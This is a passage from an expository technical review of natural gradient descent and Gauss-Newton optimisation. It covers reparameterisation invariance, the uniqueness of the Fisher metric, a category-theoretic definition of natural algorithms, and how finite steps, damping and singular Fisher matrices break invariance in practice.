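Best McKay, Wetton and colleagues (2026), in *Error whitening*, explain Gauss-Newton by following the outputs instead of the parameters. Stack the outputs on all training inputs into one vector f, and let J be the Jacobian of the whole stack. If b is the gradient of the loss with respect to these outputs, the gradient with respect to the parameters is p = Jᵀb. Under gradient flow, the outputs move at the rate

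df/dt = J dθ/dt = −JJᵀb

With M equal to the identity, Gauss-Newton gives

df/dt = −J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀb

The matrix in front of b is now the orthogonal projection onto the column space of J, which contains all the output changes that the parameters can produce to first order. The outputs move along the reachable direction closest to −b.

This gives a second proof of invariance. A change of coordinates replaces J by JA⁻¹, which has the same column space because A⁻¹ is invertible. The projection depends only on that space, so it does not change. The matrix JJᵀ generally does change, because it becomes J(AᵀA)⁻¹Jᵀ.

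For example, a network might have one parameter θ and two outputs, θ and 2θ. If b = (1, 1), gradient flow moves the outputs at (−3, −6) in the chart θ and at (−0.03, −0.06) in the chart 10θ. Gauss-Newton moves them at (−0.6, −1.2) in both charts. The second output always changes twice as fast as the first, so the outputs cannot move at −b = (−1, −1), and (−0.6, −1.2) is the closest velocity they can have.

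With a general M, Gauss-Newton projects −M⁻¹b instead of −b and measures closeness with M. When M contains the second derivatives of the loss, −M⁻¹b is the step Newton's method would take if it could adjust the outputs directly. Martens similarly describes the natural gradient as a weighted least-squares fit to the ideal change in each example's outputs.

When the parameters can produce any change in the training outputs, the projection is the identity and the parameterisation drops out of the equation for these outputs, so their speed depends only on the loss and M. Best McKay and colleagues solve several cases. For squared error, each prediction error r follows dr/dt = −r and decays exponentially. For the quartic loss r⁴/4, using the second derivatives of the loss as M gives dr/dt = −r/3, whereas M = 1 gives dr/dt = −r³. Both flows are equally independent of coordinates, but starting from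 an error of 1, the first reaches 0.01 at a time of about 14 and the second at about 5000.

They also tested the prediction for the quartic loss by training a network to fit a function of two variables made of sine waves. With the sum of the step sizes taken as elapsed time, the errors under Gauss-Newton followed the exponential solution closely, while the errors under Newton's method did not. To reduce the computation, they used compressed approximations of the matrices and discarded the negative eigenvalues of the Hessian, so the comparison is with a modified form of Newton's method.

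### Does invariance force the pullback form?

The results so far show that matrices of the form JᵀMJ are sufficient for invariance. Nilabh and Walters, in *Symmetry, Gauss-Newton, and Whitening in Neural Network Optimization*, prove a converse for parameter symmetries, such as the rescaling of ReLU neurons. They separate the directions in parameter space that affect the outputs from those along which a symmetry moves the parameters. They show that a preconditioner in what they call a natural class must have the form JᵀMJ if it is equivariant under symmetries. They also find that Gauss-Newton is the only method in this class with the best possible conditioning for convergence.

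Whitening, by contrast, is meant to make updates equally large in all directions. It involves a square root, which breaks the symmetries in a structured way. Adam also involves a square root, so its updates depend on how individual parameters are scaled.

The theorem covers only one class of preconditioners, so it doesn't make Gauss-Newton the only natural algorithm. Newton's method with the Levi-Civita connection of an output metric is also natural, and its matrix contains second derivatives of the network's outputs as well as first derivatives. The theorem is still a good reason to look for symmetric optimisers among Gauss-Newton methods.

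### What singles out the Fisher metric?

Every choice of M gives a natural algorithm, provided that M is defined on the outputs. Kristiadi and colleagues observe that standard software correctly transforms at least one metric besides the Fisher metric without extra bookkeeping. The two engineers who disagreed about the coordinates of the parameters could also disagree about the coordinates of the outputs. One might set M = 1 for the probability of heads, and the other for the log-odds.

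The main argument for the Fisher metric also requires that the metric not depend on irrelevant details of how we record the data. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the parameters, meaning that once we know the summary, the distribution of the remaining details is the same for all parameter values. For a series of coin tosses, the number of heads is a sufficient statistic, because the order of the tosses gives no further information about u. A change in u should therefore have the same length whether we record the full sequence or only the number of heads.

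Many metrics fail this test. One such metric measures a change in u by adding up the squared rates of change of the outcome probabilities. For two tosses with u = 0.1, it gives 4.56 for the four ordered outcomes but 5.84 for the three possible numbers of heads. The Fisher metric divides each square by the probability of the outcome before adding, and gives 22.2 in both cases. *Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012) proves in general that sufficient statistics leave the Fisher metric unchanged.

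Chentsov's theorem states that the Fisher metric is essentially the only metric unchanged by all sufficient statistics. The original version concerns models with finitely many possible outcomes. Any such metric defined on all these models is a constant multiple of the Fisher metric (Dowty, 2017, *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*). The proof reduces every case to one with equally likely outcomes. Let vᵢ be the rate at which the probability of outcome i changes.

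1. Renaming the outcomes loses no information. If n outcomes are equally likely, the metric must therefore treat them all alike, so the squared length is cₙ Σᵢ vᵢ² for some constant cₙ.
2. Split each outcome into k equally likely versions, for example by also recording the roll of a fair k-sided die. Each vᵢ becomes k entries of vᵢ/k, which divides the sum of squares by k. Since the die is irrelevant, the length must stay the same, so cₖₙ = k cₙ. This holds for all k and n, so cₙ = cn for a single constant c.
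3. Now let the probabilities be fractions Pᵢ = kᵢ/m, and split outcome i into kᵢ equally likely versions. All m versions are then equally likely, and the squared length is cm Σᵢ kᵢ(vᵢ/kᵢ)² = c Σᵢ vᵢ²/Pᵢ, which is c times the Fisher metric.

The result extends to irrational probabilities by continuity, which *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) includes among the theorem's assumptions. For an optimiser, the remaining constant c only rescales the learning rate.

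Dowty also reviews extensions to continuous data. One assumes invariance under all sufficient statistics, including discontinuous ones. Another requires invariance only under smooth changes of the data with smooth inverses, but the metric must be defined on all smooth positive densities on a compact space of at least two dimensions. Both assume that the metric extends to a huge collection of distributions, most of them unrelated to the model. Dowty points out that an individual model could therefore still have another natural metric of its own.

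Dowty closes this gap for exponential families, where the metric needs to be defined only on the family itself and a few families derived from it. The metric must grow in proportion to the number of independent observations and stay the same when we replace the data with the family's standard sufficient statistic. Under a mild continuity condition, the central limit theorem then gives the Fisher metric again.

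The distributions at a neural network's output are often exponential families, even though the network is not usually one in its weights, and the output is where we need to choose M. For a classifier, the theorem strongly supports the Fisher metric, because the outputs are probabilities. For a network that predicts a temperature and a pressure with squared error, we first have to invent a normal distribution with a variance for each output. The Fisher metric weights each squared change by the inverse of its variance, so choosing the variances amounts to choosing M.

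### Metrics from physics

In scientific computing, the outputs often represent a physical field, and a metric based on the physics may be better than one from probability theory. Goodbrake wants to use machine learning for problems in which the geometry comes from physical laws. The pullback of any inner product on the outputs gives a natural algorithm wherever the pullback is invertible.

Suppose a network predicts the shape of a stretched string. Adding one arch to the prediction gives the same mean squared change as adding ten narrow ripples of the same height, so the Fisher metric for normal noise gives both changes the same size. But the energy needed to stretch the string depends on the square of its slope, and is 100 times larger for the ripples. An energy metric would therefore make the optimiser take much smaller steps towards adding ripples.

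Energy natural gradient descent applies this idea to networks that solve differential equations. Best McKay and colleagues note that it is equivalent to Gauss-Newton both in the variational setting, where the solution minimises an energy, and when the equation is linear. They also cite work in which it performed worse than Gauss-Newton on a nonlinear equation. The choice of output metric therefore affects how well a network trains even when all the methods compared are natural, and a physical metric needs as much scrutiny as a statistical one.

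## The classification stated in category theory

Each proof so far covered one algorithm and the coordinate changes under which it is invariant. Goodbrake states all of these results as one condition from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. Natural gradient descent satisfies only a corrected version of this condition, and an accelerated algorithm that Goodbrake proposes as natural fails even the corrected version.

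### One square for every algorithm

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Arrows that meet end to end compose into a single arrow, and every object has an identity arrow that changes nothing. Here the objects are parameter spaces and the arrows are reparameterisations. Goodbrake uses a single object M for networks that can compute the same functions, so every arrow g goes from M to itself.

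A functor translates one category into another, taking objects to objects and arrows to arrows in a way that respects composition. Goodbrake's definition uses two functors:

- S turns a parameter space into the space of the optimiser's states. For gradient flow, the state is just θ. For Nesterov's flow it is the pair (θ, θ′), and S turns g into the map that sends (θ, θ′) to (g(θ), Aθ′). Composition works because the Jacobian of two maps in a row is the product of their Jacobians.
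- TS adds the velocity of the state. For Nesterov's flow this velocity is (θ′, θ″), so translating it involves the term D²g(θ′, θ′).

In the running example, suppose the output is 2 and falls at a constant rate of 2. The state is (2, −2) in the chart θ and (0.693, −1) in log θ. The velocity of the state is (−2, 0) in θ and (−1, −1) in log θ.

In the limit of small steps, a training algorithm supplies a function η for each parameter space, which takes a state and returns the state's velocity. The algorithm is natural if both routes through this square agree for every network, every state and every smooth reparameterisation:

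```
   S(M)  ──── η ────▶  TS(M)
    │                    │
   S(g)                TS(g)
    ▼                    ▼
   S(M)  ──── η ────▶  TS(M)
```

Mathematicians call such a family of functions a natural transformation from S to TS. Goodbrake thinks nobody had previously noticed that natural gradient descent is an example, and calls its name "a happy accident".

### The naturaliser and the table of groups

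If the square fails to commute for some arrows, we can discard them. The remaining arrows form the naturaliser, the largest subcategory on which the square commutes. It contains every object, because the square always commutes for identity arrows. Its arrows from a given parameter space to itself form the algorithm's equivariance group.

| Algorithm | Reparameterisations respected | Group | Choices with two parameters, apart from shifts |
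|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | θ̄ = Pθ + c, P a signed permutation | Symmetries of a cube, with shifts | 8 matrices |
| Gradient descent, Nesterov | θ̄ = Qθ + c, Q orthogonal | Euclidean group | An angle, with or without a reflection |
| Newton | θ̄ = Aθ + c, A invertible | Affine group | Four matrix entries |
| Natural gradient, Gauss-Newton | Every smooth reparameterisation | Diffeomorphism group | Infinitely many parameters |

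The last row applies to the flows and assumes that the Fisher or Gauss-Newton matrix is invertible. Each group contains the ones above it, since signed permutations are orthogonal, orthogonal matrices are invertible and affine maps are smooth. So if Adam is invariant under a change of coordinates, all the other algorithms in the table are too.

Adam without its square root does not fit into this ranking. It respects the reparameterisation θ ↦ log θ, which gradient descent and Newton's method do not, but it does not respect rotations.

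### Read literally, the definition admits only the zero flow

The square has the same function η in both rows. If we hold the loss and the metric fixed, η is a single vector field X on parameter space, and naturalness requires A X(θ) = X(g(θ)) for every reparameterisation g. Pick any point θ₀ and let g double all distances from it, g(θ) = θ₀ + 2(θ − θ₀). Then

g(θ₀) = θ₀ and A = 2I, so 2X(θ₀) = X(θ₀)

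and X(θ₀) = 0.

Since θ₀ was arbitrary, X is zero everywhere. If the parameter space has an edge, doubling might cross it, but we only need a map that fixes θ₀ and has Jacobian 2I there. On the positive numbers, g(θ) = θ²/2 is such a map for θ₀ = 2.

If the state includes a velocity v, there is a nonzero exception. *Geometry of Mechanics* (2024) describes the Liouville vector field, dθ/dt = 0 and dv/dt = v, which has the same form in all coordinates. It would not work as an optimiser, because the parameters never move while the stored velocity grows exponentially. Goodbrake's definition also requires the parameters to move at the stored velocity, which excludes this field and leaves no candidates. Suppose a change of coordinates g fixes the current point and has Jacobian I there, but D²g(v, v) is not zero. The state stays the same while the acceleration changes by D²g(v, v), so no single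 rule can give the acceleration from the state in all coordinates.

Goodbrake clearly doesn't intend this reading, since it would exclude natural gradient descent. The paper's calculations recompute the derivatives and the Fisher matrix in the new coordinates, so they transform the loss and the model along with the parameters. The definition should include this transformation.

### Carrying the loss and the model along

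To repair the definition, let an object be a triple (M, f, L), where the model f assigns a function to each point of M and L is the loss. An arrow to another triple (M̄, f̄, L̄) is a smooth, smoothly invertible map g with

f̄(g(θ)) = f(θ) and L̄(g(θ)) = L(θ)

Write η for the algorithm's flow on the first triple and η̄ for its flow on the second. The algorithm is natural if

TS(g)(η(s)) = η̄(S(g)(s))

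for every arrow g and every state s. Doubling distances from θ₀ now usually leads to a different triple, where the flow may be different, so the contradiction disappears.

An arrow from a triple to itself is a parameter symmetry, and part of the zero-field argument still applies to these arrows. If two hidden neurons have identical incoming and outgoing weights, swapping them leaves the parameters unchanged, so it must also leave the flow at that point unchanged. The two neurons therefore stay identical throughout training. This is true even for Adam, because a swap only reorders the parameters.

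*Generalized Optimization* (Shiebler, 2021) had already used a category whose objects are loss functions. An arrow from l to l′ is a map f with l′(f(x)) = l(x), and an optimiser is a functor from losses to update rules. Gradient descent and momentum are functorial for orthogonal maps, and Newton's method is functorial for all invertible linear maps. The proofs also work where ordinary limits are undefined, such as for polynomials with integer coefficients. But the invariance results cover only linear maps, and the objects contain no model, so there are no model outputs from which to compute the metric for natural gradient descent.

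Geometers have used such definitions for decades. Epstein (1975), in *Natural Tensors on Riemannian Manifolds*, considers tensors constructed from a space and its metric, and tests whether they are natural using maps that carry one metric to the other. *On multilinear operators commuting with Lie derivatives* defines a natural operator as a system of operators, one for each space, that commute with local reparameterisations. If the loss is an input to the operator, it is automatically transformed along with the coordinates. Kolář, Michor and Slovák, in *Natural Operations in Differential Geometry*, give the example of the exterior derivative, which turns a loss into its list of partial derivatives. So computing the derivatives is natural, and gradient descent becomes unnatural only when it uses them as an update.

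### The accelerated flow that is not natural

Goodbrake hopes to combine the speed of Nesterov's method with the naturalness of natural gradient descent in the accelerated flow

θ″ = −(r/t)θ′ − G⁻¹p

where G is the Fisher or Gauss-Newton matrix. But an engineer who started in new coordinates would leave out the term D²g(θ′, θ′), so the flow respects only affine maps.

The running example has an exact solution in each chart. We take r = 3 and start at rest from an output of 2. In the chart θ, the equation is θ″ = −(3/t)θ′ − θ, and its solution is θ = 4J₁(t)/t, where J₁ is a Bessel function. In the logarithmic chart, w = log θ and G⁻¹p = 1, so the equation is w″ = −(3/t)w′ − 1 and the output is 2exp(−t²/8).

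| Output at time t | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 3.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts θ and 10θ | 1.76 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Chart log θ | 1.76 | 1.21 | 0.65 | 0.32 |

The runs start out almost identical because the missing term grows with the square of the velocity. Smaller steps would not remove the later difference, because the runs are already the solutions in the limit of small steps.

### Repairing the acceleration

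The covariant Hessian showed how a connection can cancel second derivatives of g, and the same trick works for the acceleration. Apply the transformation rule for the connection coefficients to the velocity in both slots:

Γ̄ⁱ(θ̄′, θ̄′) = Σₖ AᵢₖΓᵏ(θ′, θ′) − D²gᵢ(θ′, θ′)

Adding the law for the acceleration, θ̄″ = Aθ″ + D²g(θ′, θ′), removes the second derivatives of g:

θ̄ᵢ″ + Γ̄ⁱ(θ̄′, θ̄′) = Σₖ Aᵢₖ(θₖ″ + Γᵏ(θ′, θ′))

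The corrected acceleration transforms like any other tangent vector, so the flow

θᵢ″ + Σⱼₖ Γⁱⱼₖθⱼ′θₖ′ + (r/t)θᵢ′ + Σⱼ (G⁻¹)ᵢⱼpⱼ = 0

is natural, provided that we compute Γ from G. The Levi-Civita formula for doing so is

Γⁱⱼₖ = ½ Σₗ (G⁻¹)ᵢₗ(∂Gₗₖ/∂θⱼ + ∂Gₗⱼ/∂θₖ − ∂Gⱼₖ/∂θₗ)

In the chart w = log θ, G = exp(2w) and the formula gives Γ = 1, so the corrected equation is w″ + (w′)² = −(3/t)w′ − 1. Substituting w = log θ recovers the equation in the chart θ. The output therefore now follows the top row of the table in all three charts, though in the logarithmic chart only until it reaches zero, which that chart does not cover.

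Alimisis, Orvieto and colleagues (2019), in *A Continuous-time Perspective for Modeling Acceleration in Riemannian Optimization*, had already studied this corrected flow on general curved spaces. For losses that are convex along the space's shortest paths, they set r = 1 + 2ζ and prove that the excess loss is at most 2ζd²/t², where d is the initial distance to the minimum. Here ζ is 1 if the space has no negative curvature, which gives Nesterov's r = 3. With negative curvature, ζ is larger and also depends on the size of the region. For example, a curvature of −1 and a diameter of 2 give ζ ≈ 2.07 and r ≈ 5.1. Neural-network losses are rarely convex in this sense, so the guarantee doesn't cover ordinary training. *Accelerated Gradient Methods for Geodesically Convex Optimization* (2022) gives algorithms with finite steps and an informal argument that they approach the same kind of flow.

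Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Natural Gradient Method for Parametric Manifold Optimization*, use the Levi-Civita connection in an accelerated natural gradient method. They put the metric on the space of functions or distributions, derive an accelerated flow there, and then fit the parameter updates to it. To avoid discretising the connection directly, they rewrite the flow with a cotangent vector as the momentum. For the flow above, the corresponding momentum is q = Gθ′, and it follows

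q′ = −(r/t)q − ½ ∂(qᵀG⁻¹q)/∂θ − p

where the derivative holds q fixed. The middle term replaces the connection coefficients. Li and colleagues call their version of it the Riemannian correction term. It vanishes for the ordinary mean-square metric, which is the same everywhere in function space, but not for the Fisher metric.

### Does the correction matter in training?

*Natural gradient descent with momentum* (Nouy and Somacal, 2026) obtains the correction from the network's outputs. Its natural heavy-ball method uses the Jacobian from before the last update to compute how that update would have changed the outputs. It then finds the update from the current point that comes closest to producing the same change, and uses it as the momentum. If M is constant, the small-step limit contains exactly the Levi-Civita term of G = E[JᵀMJ], and the method does not need to compute the coefficients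 Γ.

They compare this method with two that need less computation. The "quasi-natural" version reuses the last parameter update unchanged, so its limit is the uncorrected equation, with a general friction coefficient in place of r/t. The other version uses the actual difference in outputs over the last step. Expanding that difference for small steps of constant size shows that it contributes only half of the correction, so this version isn't natural either.

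Nouy and Somacal bound the gap between the full and quasi-natural methods by a term proportional to the squared velocity and to κ, the largest second derivative of the outputs along any unit direction in parameter space. They conclude that the quasi-natural method is accurate when the set of functions is nearly flat. But κ also depends on the coordinates. In the running example, the possible outputs lie on a straight line, yet at θ = 2, κ is 0 in the coordinate θ and 2 in the coordinate log θ.

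A network with 10 hidden neurons learned to predict the Mackey-Glass series, a standard chaotic time series. Over 50 random starts, the full method typically reached the target error in less than half as many iterations as natural gradient descent without momentum. The two versions that need less computation were much slower than the full method, but still much faster than using no momentum. On a classification task with nine clusters of points, all three heavy-ball versions performed similarly. Reusing raw parameter updates in a Nesterov-style method tended to slow convergence or cause divergence unless the momentum was reduced. The correction can evidently help, but these experiments kept each network in its usual coordinates, so they test the correction's effect on speed and not its invariance.

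### Networks of different sizes

For invertible reparameterisations, the categorical definition adds little to the equivariance groups. It may be more useful for maps that are not invertible, since arrows in a category need not be. Goodbrake would like to include projections from a large network to a smaller one that it contains, and to require that training and then projecting gives the same result as projecting and then training. A chain of ever larger networks could then help explain how training behaves as size increases. Goodbrake does not carry this out, because the nonlinearity of neural networks makes suitable projections hard to define.

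The choice of projection matters even in a linear example. Suppose a large model predicts θ₁x + θ₂x², a small one predicts θx, and the data are y = x² at the inputs 1 and 2. With squared error, natural gradient flow takes the large model towards (0, 1) and the small one towards its best fit, 1.8. If the projection deletes θ₂, the square does not commute, because θ₁ changes at the rate −θ₁ in the large model and −(θ₁ − 1.8) in the small one. If the projection instead sends each large model to its best small approximation, θ = θ₁ + 1.8θ₂, the square commutes.

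This projection depends on the training inputs, and for a nonlinear network the best small approximation may not be unique or vary smoothly. The projection also breaks the repaired definition's rule that arrows preserve the loss, because the large model can fit the data perfectly and the small one can't. Extending the theory to networks of different sizes would therefore require a new rule for relating their losses.

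## Where exact invariance is lost in practice

Natural gradient flow is invariant under every smooth reparameterisation, but only if the steps are infinitely small and the Fisher matrix is exact and invertible. Real training runs rarely meet these conditions. Engineers take finite steps, and because the Fisher matrix of a large network is often singular and too big to compute in full, they approximate it and add a damping term. Each of these changes makes the result depend on the coordinates again, sometimes only slightly and sometimes as much as in gradient descent.

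### Finite steps

In the running example, a natural gradient step with η = 0.1 from θ = 2 gives an output of 1.8 when taken in the chart θ and 2exp(−0.1) ≈ 1.8097 when taken in the chart log θ. The outputs differ because a straight move in one chart is curved in the other.

A Taylor expansion gives the size of the gap for any reparameterisation. Let v be the natural gradient velocity in the old coordinates, so that the velocity in the new ones is Av. Translating the end of the old step gives

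g(θ + ηv) = g(θ) + ηAv + ½η² D²g(v, v) + …

A step ηv in the original coordinates ends at g(θ + ηv) when mapped to the new ones, while the step computed in the new coordinates ends at g(θ) + ηAv, where A is the Jacobian of g at θ. The first endpoint minus the second is about ½η² D²g(v, v), which is zero when g is affine. For g(θ) = log θ at θ = 2, the second derivative is −1/4, so with v² = 4 and η = 0.1 the gap is about −0.005 in the logarithm, or −0.01 in the output.

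Over a fixed training time, the gaps add up to an error of first order.

| η | One step in θ | One step in log θ | Gap after one step | Gap at time 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.736 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.8097 | 0.0097 | 0.038 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0037 |

The top row resembles common practice. *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* points out that users of natural gradient methods usually set the learning rate near 1, by analogy with Newton's method. At that rate, one step takes the run in θ to the minimum, but takes the run in log θ less than two thirds of the way.

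Martens turns the expansion into a bound. Let h be the inverse of g, and let Δθ and Δθ̄ be the updates computed in the two charts. The distance between the two end points, measured in the old coordinates, is at most

|h(θ̄ + Δθ̄) − h(θ̄) − A⁻¹Δθ̄| + |A⁻¹Δθ̄ − Δθ|

The second term is zero for any preconditioner whose matrix transforms like a metric. The first is at most ½C√N |Δθ̄|², where N is the number of parameters and C bounds the second derivatives of every component of h. In the running example, h is the exponential function and C is 2 along the step, so the bound is 0.01. The actual gap is 0.0097. With a million parameters the factor √N is 1000, but this is a worst case in which every component of h is as curved as the most curved one.

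### Steps that follow a curve

Recovering invariance by taking smaller steps takes a lot of computation. *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* instead proposes better steps and ranks them by order of invariance. A method has order d if its distance from some exactly invariant path shrinks like ηᵈ, where η is the step size. The plain natural gradient has order 1.

The flow itself follows an invariant path. The midpoint method approximates this path by taking half a step, recomputing the natural gradient there, and using that direction for a full step from the original position. The Riemannian Euler method takes a different invariant path, starting in the natural gradient direction and following a geodesic, the curved-space counterpart of a straight line. Because geodesics depend only on the metric, even large steps end at the same network in every chart. But this method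 approximates the flow no more accurately than the plain method does.

Geodesics are usually too hard to compute, so the paper approximates them only to second order. Its geodesic correction has the same form as Zhou and colleagues' correction to Newton's method, using ηv as the step and the Levi-Civita connection coefficients of the Fisher metric.

| One step of 0.1 from an output of 2 | Chart θ | Chart log θ | Gap |
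|---|---|---|---|
| Plain natural gradient | 1.8 | 1.8097 | 0.0097 |
| Midpoint | 1.81 | 1.8097 | 0.0003 |
| Geodesic correction | 1.8 | 1.8006 | 0.0006 |
| Riemannian Euler | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Exact flow | 1.8097 | 1.8097 | 0 |

In this example, each plain answer lies on an exactly invariant path. A straight step in θ is a geodesic because the metric is constant in that chart, and a straight step in log θ follows the flow because the flow's velocity is constant there. We therefore can't use invariance to decide which answer is better.

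The midpoint method and the geodesic correction each take about twice as much computation per step as the plain method. The geodesic correction needs extra forward and backward passes through the network to compute its sums, and it has to solve a second linear system with the Fisher matrix. A faster variant avoids the second solve by using the previous update to estimate v inside the correction. It takes about as much computation as the plain method and still has second-order invariance.

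### Do the corrections help?

The most direct test in *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* fits a gamma distribution with shape α and rate β to 10,000 points drawn with α = β = 20. Training starts from α = β = 1 with a learning rate of 0.5. The test uses four parameterisations: (α, β), (α, 1/β), (α, ∛β) and (√α, √β).

If we replace the sample averages with their expected values, the first plain step takes β from 1 to 1.43, 1.75, 1.49 and 1.47 in the four charts. In the experiment, the plain method's loss curves differed between charts, while accurate numerical solutions of the flow and of the Riemannian Euler method each gave the same curve in all four. The midpoint and geodesic methods stayed closer to these invariant curves than the plain method did, and converged faster.

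The deep-network tests used a digit classifier with five layers of weights and autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct their inputs. The autoencoders were trained on three sets of small images (synthetic curves, handwritten digits and faces). All the natural gradient methods used the same settings and random seed, with a default learning rate of 1 and at most 140 passes through the data. Every correction made the training error fall faster per iteration. In running time, the faster geodesic variant was usually the best or close to it, but the midpoint method was best on the classifier.

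For reinforcement learning, the paper tested midpoint and geodesic versions of ACKTR, which uses an approximate natural gradient, on six simulated control tasks. The networks had two layers of 64 neurons. The learning rates, between 0.01 and 1, were those at which unmodified ACKTR earned the most reward after a million time steps, which should have favoured it. The modified versions still learned from fewer interactions than unmodified ACKTR in most tasks.

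The paper concludes that preserving invariance speeds up training. However, only the gamma experiment changed the coordinates. The others show that the corrected steps work better in the usual coordinates, which could have other causes. The paper rules out one of these, that the geodesic correction helps by imitating Newton's method more closely. If that were the cause, adding certain further terms should also help, but a version with those terms worked only at the beginning of training.

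### Damping

The natural gradient can be enormous in directions where the Fisher matrix F is close to zero, and a local approximation of the loss is unreliable that far away. Lowering the learning rate would shorten the step in every direction, including those where its length was already reasonable or too short. Martens instead recommends damping, as for Newton's method. Replacing F with F + λI mostly shortens the step in directions where F is small compared with λ. In experiments with Hessian-free optimisation, which often amounts to natural gradient descent, damped steps at full length made much more progress than undamped steps rescaled to the best length.

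The price is again a dependence on the coordinates. An engineer who damps in the new coordinates uses F̄ + λI, which in the old coordinates is

Aᵀ(F̄ + λI)A = F + λAᵀA

The same λ therefore means 100 times as much damping in the chart 10θ as in θ, and 1/θ² times as much in log θ.

| Rate of change of θ at θ = 2 | Chart θ | Chart 10θ | Chart log θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damping | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| λ = 0.01 | −1.98 | −1 | −1.995 |
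| λ = 1 | −1 | −0.02 | −1.6 |

Smaller steps don't help here, because these are already the rates of the flow. If λ is very large, F hardly matters and the method becomes gradient descent with a learning rate of η/λ.

One remedy is to damp with a matrix that transforms as F does. In the running example, replacing F by F + λF would give a rate of −1 in all three charts when λ = 1, but with several parameters this only shrinks every component of the step by the same factor. In the deep-network experiments above, the damping term was a multiple of the diagonal of F, which keeps the update invariant to separate rescalings of the parameters but not to rotations.

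Another remedy is to choose a damping matrix once and transform it whenever the coordinates change. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested this on a language model's internal activations instead of its weights. When the damping matrix was transformed, the natural gradient direction stayed the same under changes of coordinates to within 10⁻¹². Resetting the matrix to the identity changed the direction by an amount comparable to its own size. The same algebra applies to weights. The objection to gradient descent's hidden metric also applies here, because someone has to choose the coordinates in which the matrix is initially the identity.

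Heavy damping also makes higher-order corrections pointless, because the path they refine is not invariant. In the deep-network tests, damping started at 45, and the midpoint and geodesic corrections stayed off until it fell below 5 for the curves dataset, 10 for the digits and 0.1 for the faces. Damping reached these thresholds within a few iterations.

*Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* mentions initialisation as another source of dependence on the parameterisation. Drawing θ at random from a normal distribution gives different starting networks than drawing log θ from the same distribution. The definition of equivariance avoids this problem by assuming matching starting points. In practice, an engineer who writes a network in new coordinates will often also use a standard random initialisation in those coordinates, and according to the paper there is no clear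 way to make this choice independent of the parameterisation.

### Singular Fisher matrices

A Fisher matrix computed on a finite dataset has limited rank. Each image in a ten-class problem contributes at most 9 to the rank, because the ten probabilities must sum to 1. With 50,000 images the rank is at most 450,000, so the Fisher matrix of a network with a million parameters has no inverse.

Goodbrake says in a footnote that one can use a pseudo-inverse instead. The standard choice, the Moore-Penrose inverse, gives the solution d of Fd = p with the smallest Euclidean length, so the result depends on the coordinates.

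*Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (van Oostrum, Müller and Ay, 2022) gives a small example, which we can write as a network with output θ₁x + θ₂x². The only training input is x = 1, where the parameters (2, 1) give the output θ₁ + θ₂ = 3, and the loss is the square of this output. We compare these coordinates with a chart that stores θ₁/2 instead of θ₁.

| | Chart (θ₁, θ₂) | Chart (θ₁/2, θ₂) |
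|---|---|---|
| Gradient p | (6, 6) | (12, 6) |
| Rows of F | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (4, 2) and (2, 1) |
| Shortest solution of Fd = p | (3, 3) | (2.4, 1.2) |
| Converted to (θ₁, θ₂) | (3, 3) | (4.8, 1.2) |
| Rate of change of the training output | −6 | −6 |

The flow moves along −d, so the parameters take different paths in the two charts. This violates Goodbrake's definition of a natural algorithm, which requires the parameters' velocities to match. Damping has the same problem even with a tiny λ, because (F + λI)⁻¹p approaches the Moore-Penrose solution as λ goes to zero.

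The last row of the table is no coincidence. Van Oostrum and colleagues prove that the velocity of the function is the same in both charts for every smooth reparameterisation, and for every generalised inverse, meaning any matrix F⁺ with FF⁺F = F. We can see why by writing F = JᵀMJ and p = Jᵀb, both computed on the same data. A solution of Fd = p then exists, and a change of coordinates can only replace it with another solution. If two solutions differ by n, then Fn = 0, so

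nᵀFn = (Jn)ᵀM(Jn) = 0

Since M is positive definite, Jn = 0, and the two solutions move the outputs in the same way.

Van Oostrum and colleagues argue that this is the invariance that matters, since a model's performance depends on its function and not on which parameters produce it. This is convincing if the metric measures changes in the whole function, but a Fisher matrix computed on the training data measures changes only in the training outputs. In the example, the prediction at the unseen input x = 2 is 2θ₁ + 4θ₂, which changes at a rate of −18 in the first chart and −14.4 in the second, although the training output changes equally fast in both. The choice of coordinates can therefore affect how an overparameterised network generalises.

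Even the training outputs are invariant only if p and F come from the same data. Suppose F comes from one example with output θ₁, while the gradient comes from another and equals (1, 1). The Moore-Penrose update is then −η(1, 0). If we store θ₁ + θ₂ instead of θ₂, F stays the same but the gradient becomes (0, 1), so the update is zero. Estimating F and the gradient on different batches therefore reintroduces a dependence on coordinates that would otherwise cancel.

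The theorem also requires the change of coordinates to have a smooth inverse. In the running example, the map θ = 2 + γ³ fails this condition at γ = 0. The derivative of the output with respect to γ is zero there, so no update of γ changes the output to first order. Van Oostrum and colleagues use such a cubic map to prove that an update rule can be independent of every smooth parameterisation only if it never changes the function.

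Exact invariance can also be lost where the set of possible functions crosses itself, like a figure of eight. Two different parameter settings give the same function at the crossing, but each can move it only along its own branch. The paper shows that, away from such singular points, the parameters can produce every direction of movement within the model, except at a set of functions with measure zero. Where they can, the update gives the model's true natural gradient.

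### The empirical Fisher matrix

Computing the Fisher matrix with the training labels, instead of labels drawn from the model's predictions, preserves invariance but changes the metric. Suppose a network has outputs θ₁ and θ₂ on two training examples, both targets are 0, and the current errors are 1 and 10. With squared error, the natural gradient flow is (−1, −10), which reduces both errors at the same relative rate. The empirical Fisher matrix weights each example by its squared error, so the flow becomes (−1, −0.1). The example with the larger error now improves more slowly in every coordinate system.

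The weights also shrink to zero as the errors do, so steps can become very large near a good fit. Martens considers raising the empirical Fisher matrix to a power between ½ and 1 before inverting it, since Adam and related methods use the power ½. On the loss θ²/2, the iteration converges only if the power is below 1 and the learning rate falls to zero fast enough, and then only about as fast as the learning rate falls. Martens also cites comparisons on neural networks in which the Gauss-Newton matrix performed much better than the empirical Fisher matrix.

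### Diagonal approximations

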